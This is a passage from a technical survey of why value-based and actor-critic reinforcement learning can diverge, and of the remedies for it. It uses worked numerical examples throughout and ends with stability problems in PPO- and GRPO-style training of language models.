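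Normalisation alone would not be enough to stop the weights from diverging. Suppose three states have the features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), all of length 1. The first state leads to itself and the second leads to the third. The agent updates the first two equally often and never updates the third. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.9. The weights approach a fixed ratio at which the second state's value is about 0.85w₂, where w₂ is the second weight, and its target is 0.9w₂, so w₂ keeps growing. With a step size of 0.1, it grows by about 0.15% per update. A penalty of 0.016 would stop the growth, compared with the theorem's value of 0.2.

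The theorem still assumes bounded weights, shrinking step sizes and a fixed source of data. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it does not give the network width needed.

Under the theorem's conditions, learning can converge to useless values. If all the network's weights are zero, its predictions, gradient and penalties are also zero, whatever the rewards, so zero weights are always a fixed point. But the stability condition allows only one fixed point in the region. If the region includes zero, a network that meets the condition everywhere must converge to predicting zero for every state and action. A network that learns useful values with these penalties must therefore violate the condition somewhere. The theorem does not guarantee a useful critic, though the bound on the off-policy term still helps explain why normalisation works.

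### Q-learning without a target network

In practice, Gallici and colleagues rarely needed the penalty. When they tested Baird's counterexample with a hidden layer of 16 units, layer normalisation plus a small penalty made learning converge. Normalisation accounted for most of the improvement, and the penalty made little difference on its own. They conclude that normalisation alone can't stabilise every problem, whereas Yue and colleagues report that it resolved the divergence in Baird's counterexample.

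Their algorithm, PQN, is a form of Q-learning with layer normalisation and no target network or large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and learns from the newest data. Its targets mix rewards over several steps with bootstrapped values:

R_t = r_t + γ [λ R_{t+1} + (1 − λ) max Q(s_{t+1}, a′)]

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary one-step targets, and setting it to 1 uses only real rewards until the end of the collected sequence.

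On Atari, PQN outscored Double DQN with about one-sixteenth as many network updates. It reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 games, with three runs per game. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) reports that PQN overtakes Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, at about 260 million frames, somewhat more than the 200 million usual for Rainbow. But PQN takes about an hour and a half per game, while Rainbow takes around three days. Kooi and colleagues then raised PQN's score by 80% by redesigning the layers that process the image, without changing the learning algorithm, so the stability of its updates was evidently not the only limit on its performance.

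These results do not isolate the effect of normalisation, because fresh data and multi-step targets also help stability. On ten selected games, removing layer normalisation made PQN much worse, but so did setting λ to 0 instead of 0.65. PQN does not depend entirely on fresh data, since a version with a replay buffer of a million experiences reached the same final score, although training took about six times as long.

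### Scarce offline data

Yue and colleagues tested normalisation on fixed datasets. In a walking task, layer normalisation kept the largest eigenvalue of their divergence test low and the value estimates steady. Weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the features, reduced divergence less. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made little difference.

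They then added layer normalisation to diff-QL, an offline method that trains its policy partly by imitation. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. With weak imitation, diff-QL did fairly well at first on a dataset from the largest maze, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With strong imitation, the values stayed bounded, but the robot never learned to reach the goal because the data contained too many poor routes. With layer normalisation, they could use weak imitation without divergence. Across six datasets from three mazes, with ten seeds each, the average score rose from 29.6 to 80.8, compared with 77.2 for the best earlier method they compared.

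Normalisation also helped a lot when training used only 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets. The total score of conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the values of actions outside the data, rose from about 50 to 300. TD3 with an added imitation term improved from 70 to 228. But 300 points is only about 33 per task, and the best methods average over 90 with all the data. Normalisation prevented the explosion but couldn't replace the missing experience. It made little difference on the full datasets, where the algorithms already worked well.

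Yue and colleagues also tried an online version of SAC without a target network on two simulated robots. Adding layer normalisation raised its score from close to zero to the level of ordinary SAC.

### Many updates per sample

Learning from few samples often means training on each one many times. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case by giving a SAC agent 1,000 random samples and updating its networks up to 100,000 times before letting it collect more. Its value estimates grew enormously, even for the state-action pairs it was training on. The agent could still learn afterwards, but it first needed a long time and a lot of new data to undo the inflated estimates. Overfitting to early experience, which researchers had blamed for such failures, does not easily explain this result, because an overfitted critic should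 at least predict its training data well.

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the actor was choosing unfamiliar actions with inflated values, and that momentum in the Adam optimiser then amplified the errors. When they kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer, the values diverged much less. Weight decay and dropout helped, but not enough, and taking the minimum of two critics, as SAC does, did not prevent the problem.

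Their remedy divides the last hidden layer's feature list by its length:

f → f / ‖f‖

*Output feature normalisation* keeps the features at length 1, so the last layer's weights have to set the scale of the values. It stopped the divergence in the 1,000-sample test, and the agent began learning as soon as new data arrived. The average value was about 10% of the undiscounted return, as expected with rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99.

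On 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, the method clearly improved SAC at both 8 and 32 updates per step of experience. At 8 updates, it matched agents that made 32 and periodically reset their networks. It also made progress on difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where its results were comparable to TD-MPC2's. In the stress test by Bu and colleagues, by contrast, layer normalisation prevented divergence but lowered the return, so the effect on performance seems to depend on the network and the task.

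### Batch normalisation

*Batch normalisation* uses a similar formula but calculates the mean and variance of each feature across a batch of training examples. An example's output therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. When the network is in use, it normally switches to running averages of past means and variances. Supervised learning usually has one data distribution, so the batch statistics and running averages are similar. An off-policy critic has at least two distributions, because it trains on old actions from the buffer but must also evaluate the current policy's actions.

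Suppose the torques in the buffer average 0, but the current policy's torques average 0.8. If the critic normalises a batch of the new actions using that batch's own mean, it removes most of this difference. It then rates the new actions almost as if they were typical actions from the buffer, and the actor learns from those ratings.

*An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Wang, Sudun and colleagues, 2025) found that, in an algorithm that learns robot control from images, using batch statistics when updating the actor made the value estimates inaccurate and greatly reduced performance. Using running averages at that step instead made learning stable and gave better results than no normalisation. Larger batches did not fix the problem, so random variation between batches was not the main cause. Mixing old actions into the batch did help, and with one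 old action for every two new ones, performance was at least as good as with running averages.

Bootstrapped targets raise a similar problem. Learning failed when Wang and colleagues never refreshed the running averages in the target network. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes an earlier solution from 2019, which normalises old and new actions together and removes the target network. The 2024 algorithm CrossQ also works without a target network, using modified batch normalisation and a wider critic.

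Layer normalisation avoids these complications because it treats each example separately. In PQN, batch normalisation throughout the network lowered scores on some Atari games, but applying it to the raw inputs worked well in Craftax, a survival game with thousands of mostly empty input values.

### When a penalty makes the values worse

Penalties on the weights are riskier than their use in supervised learning suggests. In ordinary regression, a stronger penalty always makes the weights smaller overall. In linear TD learning, a penalty of strength η moves the fixed point to the solution of (M + ηI)w = b. With off-policy data, M can have negative eigenvalues, so increasing η can bring an eigenvalue of M + ηI towards zero and make the weights grow.

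In Kolter's two-state process with 71.2% of updates on the first state, M is a single number, about −0.00003. The correct weight is close to 1, but the fixed point varies widely with the penalty:

| Penalty | Weight at the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 |
| 0.00004 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 |
| 0.0002 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.17 |

A penalty of 0.00004 stops TD learning from diverging, but it then converges to values about 21 times too high.

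In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter (2022) constructed a three-state problem with two features that can represent the true values almost exactly. With one data distribution, the error at the fixed point goes to infinity when the regularisation penalty is about 0.063. TD updates would also diverge on this distribution without the penalty, so the comparison is with solving directly for the unpenalised fixed point. With another distribution, predicting zero for every state is at least as accurate as the penalised solution, whatever the penalty's strength.

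A penalty strong enough to make M + ηI positive definite rules out these infinities, as Gallici and colleagues' theorem does for networks. But Manek and Kolter show that the same penalty can make a useful solution worse than predicting zero. They also found three data distributions for which no single penalty works well on all three. This matters for an online agent because its data changes with its policy.

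They saw similar behaviour in a small neural network with three hidden units. Over 100 training runs, the penalty made the results more consistent but increased the error. At one off-policy distribution, the error rose near a penalty of 0.001 before falling again. They recommend testing penalties across several orders of magnitude. Gallici and colleagues advise adding a penalty only where layer normalisation alone fails.

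### Adding noise in very wide networks

*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (October 2026) proves a theorem about a two-layer network with infinitely many neurons, using the distribution of their parameters. Each neuron's parameters change according to the average TD update, a penalty of strength λ that pulls them towards zero, and random noise of strength τ. Unlike in the constant-kernel theory of wide networks, the parameters can change enough for the neurons to learn new features.

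If the target were frozen, the noise and the penalty would bring the distribution to a unique best fit at a rate set by ρτ. Here ρ measures how quickly the noisy process settles. But the bootstrapped target moves as the network learns, and a constant L_p limits how strongly that movement affects the best fit. The theorem proves that the distribution converges to a single limit if

ρτ > L_p

The gap between the current fit and the best fit to the current target then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(ρτ − L_p)t). This means the network approaches its target faster than the target moves away. The same argument applies to off-policy soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version.

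The noise and the penalty also bias the values. If the network can represent the true values and the data is on-policy, the root-mean-square error is at most

√(τD / (1 − γ))

D is the difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a parameter distribution that gives the true values and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ/λ. Reducing the noise narrows the normal distribution, which increases D. The product τD approaches λ/2 times the average squared size of the parameters, so this bound does not vanish.

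The paper gives an explicit penalty sufficient for convergence. For tanh neurons at γ = 0.99, λ has to be at least about 4. If the average squared size of the parameters is 1, the low-noise error bound is then about 14. Predictions from such a network always lie between −1 and 1, so the bound gives no useful information about accuracy. A better estimate of ρ could allow a weaker penalty.

The proof assumes infinite width, continuous time and exact average updates, so it gives no guarantee for a finite network trained on samples. The paper also reports tests of finite networks on two MinAtar games with fixed policies. In Asterix, the TD errors of the unregularised network eventually grew, and regularisation prevented this. In Breakout, training was stable without regularisation. Most of the benefit came from the penalty rather than the noise. The experiments did not measure ρ or L_p, so they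 do not show whether either network met the condition.

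## Keeping the data close to the policy

The remedies described so far let an agent keep bootstrapping heavily from off-policy data. An agent can also bootstrap less, by basing its targets more on real rewards and less on its own estimates, or learn from data closer to what its policy would produce.

### Bootstrapping less

An *n-step return* adds up n real rewards before using an estimate:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ V(sₙ)

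The estimate has a weight of only γⁿ, so its errors do less damage. In the two-state example, where the values are w and 2w and the agent updates only the first state, the target becomes 2γⁿw and the update is

w ← w + α (2γⁿ − 1) w

At γ = 0.9, the weight grows if n is 6 or less and shrinks if n is 7 or more. At γ = 0.99, it shrinks only if n is 69 or more. Ten-step targets reduced soft divergence more than any other change in the 2018 Atari study.

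A *λ-return* averages the n-step returns of every length, giving the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. PQN uses λ-returns as its targets. The estimates in such a target have a total weight of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 when λ = 0 but only 0.47 when λ = 0.9, just low enough to make the weight in the two-state example shrink. A larger λ also helps accuracy. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound for on-policy linear learning, the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which lowers it from 10 to 1.9 when γ and λ are both 0.9.

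Longer returns are noisier. If every reward has independent noise of the same size, the rewards in a ten-step return together have about three times the noise of a single reward at γ = 0.99.

Multi-step targets can also cause the agent to learn about the wrong policy. Suppose Q-learning uses the records of the bus manager who decides by coin toss. With one-step targets, it correctly values replacing a high-mileage engine at 4.31 and keeping it at 4.08. A two-step target also includes the reward from the manager's next random decision. The values then settle at 2.55 for replacing and 2.67 for keeping, so the agent never replaces an engine. A replay buffer causes a milder version of this problem because it contains data from past policies.

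### Importance weighting

Importance weights, which gradient methods also use off-policy, correct for the difference between the two policies. An action's weight is the ratio

ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the policy the agent is learning about and b is the one that gathered the data. The agent multiplies each return by the product of the ratios for the actions that led to it. Returns that π would produce more often than b count for more, and the weighted average is correct.

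The product averages 1 but can vary enormously. Suppose there are two actions, b chooses between them by coin toss, and π prefers one of them with the same probability at every step:

| Probability of the preferred action under π | The two possible ratios | Variance of the product over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 and 0.2 | about 20,000 |
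| 1 | 2 and 0 | about 1 million |

If π always takes the preferred action, the product is zero unless the coin lands on that action 20 times in a row. This happens in about one in a million sequences, and that sequence has a weight of about a million.

Multiplying each one-step update by its own ratio avoids the long product of ratios, but it doesn't change how often the agent updates each state. The original two-state example has no choice of action, so every ratio is 1 and the learned weight still diverges.

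### Emphatic TD

Sutton, Mahmood and White proposed *emphatic TD* in 2016 to correct the balance of updates between states. It gives more weight to a state if the policy being evaluated would often reach it from other states the agent updates. The agent keeps a running number F, which it updates using the previous action's ratio, and multiplies each TD update by it:

F ← 1 + γ ρ F

w ← w + α F ρ δ x(s)

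In the second line, ρ is the ratio for the current action.

Suppose both states in the two-state example offer two actions, left, which leads to the first state, and right, which leads to the second. The data comes from choosing actions by coin toss, while the agent evaluates a policy that always goes right. Both states receive equally many updates. At γ = 0.9, the average update is 0.8w in the first state and −0.4w in the second, so ordinary TD learning diverges as before.

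With emphatic TD, F is always 1 in the first state, because the agent gets there by going left, and that action has a ratio of zero. In the second state, F averages 19. The two updates now add up to 0.8w − 19 × 0.4w = −6.8w, so the weight shrinks on average. In general, this weighting makes the average linear update stable as long as the data-gathering policy sometimes takes every action the evaluated policy takes.

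But F is extremely noisy. Each move to the right multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 1, so after 20 consecutive moves it is about 287,000. The square of F grows by a factor of about 3.24 with probability ½, which makes its variance infinite. Sutton and Barto's textbook reports that this noise makes it almost impossible to get consistent results on Baird's counterexample, even though emphatic TD should converge in theory.

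*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) proves that parameters can stay bounded even when the noise has infinite variance. The theorem requires a stable average update and suitable step sizes, among other conditions. It describes long-run behavior and does not limit how large the parameters become during training.

### PPO's clipped updates

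PPO avoids long products of ratios by keeping its data fresh. The agent collects a batch with its current policy, makes several passes of updates over it, and then discards it. During those passes the policy drifts away from the one that gathered the batch. For each action, PPO maximises the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. A is the *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted, and developers usually compute it from a λ-return. The clip function limits ρ to the given range, and c is typically 0.2.

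Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than predicted. PPO raises its probability, but that sample stops raising it once it passes 0.6. If the action turned out worse, the sample stops lowering the probability once it falls below 0.4. These limits correspond to ratios of new to old probability of 1.2 and 0.8, as in the mildest row of the table. PPO uses one ratio per action and ignores changes in how often the agent visits each state, which matters little while the old and new policies are close. Even with clipping, updates for other states can push the probability past these limits, because the policy uses the same parameters for all states.

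Nearly on-policy data limits the off-policy term in the critic's update, but not the nonlinear term, which made Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral diverge. The values the critic has to predict also change with every policy update. Mehta and Meyn (2026) add in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that actor-critic methods were originally expected to converge because they were unbiased gradient descent, and that popular versions no longer are because of how they reduce variance. Existing proofs for PPO cover special cases such as extremely wide networks.

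### When the policy depends on the values

Even with linear value functions and on-policy data, an agent that improves its policy may not converge, because its data changes with its weights. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro proved in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) that linear SARSA converges in a finite problem if the agent keeps exploring and its action probabilities change gradually enough as the weights change. A nearly greedy policy can change abruptly, because a tiny change in the weights can switch which action it rates best. SARSA may then *chatter*, meaning that its weights keep moving within a bounded region without converging.

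For Q-learning with a fixed data-gathering policy, Melo and colleagues give a much stricter condition in a corrected version of the paper. The average squared value of the actions in the data must be more than 2γ² times that of the actions that look best. This must hold for any weights used to compute the values and any weights used to decide which actions look best. If all actions have features of the same length, the condition is impossible to meet once γ reaches about 0.71. Melo and colleagues say that practitioners will seldom meet it. They interpret it to mean that when future rewards matter a lot, data from one policy is a safe guide only to similar policies.

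### Why linear Q-learning can stay bounded

Q-learning can meet that requirement by gathering its own data. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent acts almost greedily. This is an early version of the 2024 result that Liu and colleagues extended in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. With probability ε, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise, it uses a *softmax*, which picks each action with probability proportional to

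exp(κ Q(s, a)), where κ = κ₀ / max(1, ‖w‖)

A larger κ makes the policy favour high-valued actions more strongly. Dividing κ₀ by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, keeps the policy from becoming greedier just because the weights have grown. Suppose κ₀ is 100, the weights have length 50, and two actions have estimated values of 30 and 29. Then κ is 2, and the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the higher-valued action. If all the weights double, the gap between the values doubles but κ halves, so this ratio stays the same.

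The proof extends the argument for on-policy TD learning. On-policy data pulls large weights inwards with a strength of at least (1 − γ) times the average squared value. Random moves weaken the pull, because the target assumes the best next action but the agent sometimes takes another. If the agent is greedy except for its random moves, the strength is still at least

[(1 − γ) − γ √(ε/(1 − ε))] × (average squared value)

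This is positive if ε is below (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²), which is 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01% at γ = 0.99. The pull grows with the square of the weights and the push from the rewards only in proportion to them, so the average update points inwards once the weights are far enough from zero. A large enough κ₀ makes the softmax close enough to greedy for the same argument to work.

A process can be pulled inward on average and still be unbounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, construct one that is usually pulled towards zero but at step n jumps by about n^(1/4) with probability 1/n. The jumps become rarer but never stop, and they grow without limit. Linear Q-learning avoids this because one update can change the weights w by at most a constant times the step size times (‖w‖ + 1). For problems with finitely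 many states and actions, this bound let them prove that the weights approach a bounded region with probability one, and at what rate.

They describe the adaptive temperature as a restoring force that maintains exploration when the weights are large. But Meyn's bound gives a weaker guarantee when more moves are random, which suggests that most of the stability comes from near-greedy data. The temperature seems to keep the policy smooth enough for the proof.

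This is all consistent with Baird's counterexample, where the data come from a policy that takes the dashed action six times out of seven, however large the values become. With a near-greedy agent, the solid action would look best once the seventh state's value became inflated. The agent would then spend most of its time in that state, where updates pull the value down.

Meyn tested this on a version of Baird's problem in which the seventh state gives a reward. With half the moves random, Q-learning converged at γ = 0.95 but diverged at γ = 0.99. With far fewer random moves, it was stable at γ = 0.99 too. Liu and colleagues also found that the weights stayed bounded at γ = 0.99 with ε = 0.1, far above Meyn's limit. But in their version every action leads to the seventh state, which makes the test much easier.

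### Bounded but wrong

The bounded region can be huge. In a problem with seven states, two actions, Baird's features and no rewards, the correct values are all zero. But the explicit constant in Liu and colleagues' proof allows weights with a typical length of about 11,000, even if we generously assume a strong inward pull.

The weights may also settle on a bad solution even when a perfect one exists. Mehta and Meyn built a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One of its two features is the optimal value function itself, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right, but with near-greedy data there is another stable solution close to (0, 1). They ran Q-learning 500 times from the same starting weights, chosen near the boundary between the two solutions, and about half of the runs settled on each.

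The bad solution persists because an agent following it rarely collects the data that would correct it. In the first state, the best policy has a long-run cost of 2.92, while the bad solution's policy has a cost of 6.56. Taking the better action once would lower that to 5.10, but the bad solution's estimate for that action is 8.57. Since only one move in 1,000 is random, the agent almost never tries the better action.

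Choosing every action at random works better in this problem. The only solution is then the correct one, and learning reaches it from any starting point. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this success, and they show that fixed data-gathering policies can leave other problems with no solution. Minimizing the Bellman error by descent does not avoid the difficulty, because with near-greedy data the error also has two local minima in this problem. Mehta and Meyn suggest running Q-learning several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

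With a single weight, near-greedy Q-learning provably converges to one of a finite number of solutions. With two weights, it may in theory cycle forever, and with more weights its behaviour can be even more complicated.

### The price of fresh data

Collecting fresh data takes little more than computing time in a simulator, but in the real world it can be too slow to be practical. Tests on simulated robots routinely use a million decisions. An agent that made one decision per month for each bus engine in a fleet of 1,000 buses would need about 83 years to collect that many. If it used PPO, it would also discard each batch of data after a few passes.

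To get fresh data, the agent must also try actions that look bad. Replacing a low-mileage engine at random loses about 1.03 in long-run value, but a random drug dose could kill a patient. Meyn's theorem assumes that the agent never stops making random moves. Making them less often reduces the danger but also slows the discovery of mistakes. With two actions and a 0.01% chance of a random move (ε), an otherwise greedy agent would try the worse-looking action about once every 20,000 visits to a state.

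A hospital that learns from its own records avoids experimenting on patients, but its doctors have already chosen the actions. The data don't change when the value estimates become inflated, so the boundedness theorem doesn't apply. The hospital can still use importance weighting if it can estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, but over long courses of treatment the variance stays manageable only for policies close to the doctors' own.

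## Reinforcement learning of language models

Training language models is now the largest use of deep reinforcement learning, and much of this training no longer uses a value function. Developers can keep the training data close to the policy far more easily than a hospital can, because a language model can write new answers on demand and a wrong answer to a practice problem harms nobody.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model is the policy, the next token is the action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Training starts from a *pretrained* model, which has already learned to predict large amounts of text. In the simplest set-up, a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tokens before the last get no reward. Developers usually set γ to 1, and the total reward stays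 finite because every answer ends.

### A critic for every token

PPO trains a second network as a critic, which predicts the final reward after each token. With no rewards along the way, a token's TD error δ is the change in that prediction. For the last token, it is the reward minus the last prediction. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the TD errors from that point on:

A = δ₁ + λ δ₂ + λ² δ₃ + …

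Suppose the critic's predictions before each token of a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the answer is right and earns a reward of 1. The TD errors are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. With λ = 0 these are also the advantages, so PPO makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction dropped after it. With λ = 1 the later predictions cancel, and each advantage is the reward minus the prediction before that token: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The critic then serves only as a baseline, with no bootstrapping.

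*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO failed when models wrote long chains of reasoning. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% in the critic's target 100 tokens before the end, and almost none at 1,000 tokens. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions. The critic also started as a copy of a network trained to score finished answers, so it gave unfinished text low values. This inflated the advantages of early tokens, and the model learned to write shorter and worse answers.

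Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They trained the critic on answers from the starting model before letting the policy change, and they set λ to 1 in the critic's targets while keeping it below 1 for the policy. The critic's training then became ordinary regression on observed rewards. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Method | Correct answers |
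|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and no bootstrapping in its targets | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

Removing bootstrapping from the critic's targets added 12.5 points. Also removing it from the policy's advantages brought the score back down to 29.4%, because the updates became noisier.

### Scoring answers against each other

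Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. Each answer's advantage is

A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. GRPO makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely. If the second answer was sound until an error in its last line, the tokens before the error still get an advantage of −1. A critic could give each token its own advantage.

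Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with rare successes or failures don't get this extra weight. If all four scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025).

GRPO removes bootstrapping from the deadly triad. Its baseline is an average of real scores, so it stays between 0 and 1, and updating the network doesn't change scores it has already received. Self-excitation therefore can't occur. Training the policy still involves the other two ingredients, function approximation and off-policy data. All prompts share the same parameters, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others. The answers are slightly off-policy if the model has changed since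 generating them. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping and changes only how it turns rewards into advantages.

Training can still fail because the model learns from its own answers. A bad update produces a worse policy, which then generates the answers used in the next update. Developers see the reward collapse rather than the value estimates explode.

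### Losing variety

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If it collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and GRPO has no differences left to learn from. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* attributes the collapse partly to clipping. PPO usually limits the change to 20% of a token's current probability, so a sample can raise a rare token's probability only from 0.01 to 0.012, and unusual choices become more likely only slowly.

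One adjustment raises the upper limit, often to 28%. Another limits the change in the probability itself instead of the ratio. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) compared this second adjustment with ordinary PPO on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on them. With λ = 1, PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed, whereas limiting the change in probability kept training stable.

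### Stale answers

Agents that write software or use tools can take hundreds of turns on one task. In one coding experiment in *PEARL* (2026), generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though generation had four times as many graphics processors (GPUs) as training. To keep GPUs busy, developers train *asynchronously*, updating the model while other copies of it are still generating attempts. One attempt may then contain tokens from several versions of the model.

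Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model asynchronously. Training collapsed after about 160 steps with GRPO and after about 90 with VAPO, a method that uses a critic. GRPO is especially prone to stale data because each finished attempt must wait for the slowest one in its group.

PPO's clipping misses some stale tokens. If a token in a bad answer is now ten times as likely as when the model wrote it, PPO still applies a correction ten times the usual size. Hou and colleagues instead discarded every token whose ratio of new to old probability fell outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics. They used the old probabilities recorded during generation. With this change, GRPO trained stably, and their own method, which adds a critic, ran for about 1,000 steps. The developers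 of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used that method in its training.

### Two programs, one set of weights

Even a new answer can be off-policy. Developers generate text with one program and compute updates with another, because each is faster at its task. The two programs load the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If these probabilities differ at random by about 1% per token, the probabilities the two programs assign to a whole 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7.

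Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blamed the mismatch on the number format. The standard 16-bit format, BF16, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. The older FP16 covers a smaller range but is eight times as precise, and it made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. In comparisons on the same 1,460 problems, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy with one training framework and 84% with another before collapsing. Adding an importance weight for each token, capped at 3, only delayed the collapse. Weighting each whole answer instead, and discarding answers whose weight exceeded the cap, was stable but slow and reached 95%. Switching both the training and inference programs to FP16 gave 99%.

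A controlled experiment confirmed that the mismatch can cause collapse by itself. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The experiment used each batch for a single update, so the answers were never stale. With a standard generation program, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280. With the exact program, the reward kept rising and reached 0.75.

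The same experimenters found that, in a small model's first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction indicated by their advantages with the standard program, and none did with the exact program. Warning signs were inconsistent. In Qi and colleagues' precision study, the mismatch grew before every collapse. But in one of the zero-mismatch comparisons, a standard measure of how far the policy had moved looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

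*Mixture-of-experts* models are especially vulnerable because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. *Routing replay* records the choices made during generation and reuses them in training. But *PR2* (2026) warns that recorded routes become outdated as the model changes, and proposes predicting how the routes will change.

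Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a better importance weight. If the trainer gives a token probability p, its exact weight is

p + (1 − p) e^ε

where ε is the disagreement between the two programs, measured in log-odds. Suppose e^ε is 2. A token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.01, but one with p = 0.1 gets 1.9. A fixed cap on the weight therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the size of ε hardly depends on p, so they capped e^ε instead, at 3.3. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and averaged the accuracy over five tests and three training runs:

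| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Discarding tokens with extreme weights | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Capping the disagreement | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 helped much less here than in the 2025 experiments. Those experiments combined it with importance weights when training mixture-of-experts models, which may explain part of the difference. The new cap's gains over discarding tokens are also small compared with the variation between runs.

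The corrections can also ruin training. When Yu and colleagues replaced their cap on the first model with a fixed weight limit of 1.13 that affected a similar share of tokens, accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below its starting level. Adding a lower limit to their own cap reduced accuracy to 6.0%.

### Bringing critics back

GRPO assigns a single advantage to each attempt, which causes problems on long tasks. An agent may make one decisive mistake in 50 turns, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that group methods can't distinguish it from the irrelevant steps. The paper also describes critics as badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are sparse. Some critic-free methods assign credit more finely by comparing steps that different attempts took from the same situation, as *TRCA* (2026) describes, but this requires situations to recur.

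In their critic study, Qi and colleagues isolated what made critics unstable. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99, for both the policy and the critic's targets, was enough to destabilise training again. The critic's predictions left the range from 0 to 1, so they soft-diverged in the sense of the 2018 Atari study. Qi and colleagues passed the network's output z through a function that can't leave that range:

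V = ½ + arctan(z)/π

Training then became stable, and it improved further when they also removed bootstrapping from the critic's targets. The usual check on a critic, the share of variation in the targets that it explains, had been misleading. With bootstrapped targets, this share soon approached 100% while the policy was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier predictions.

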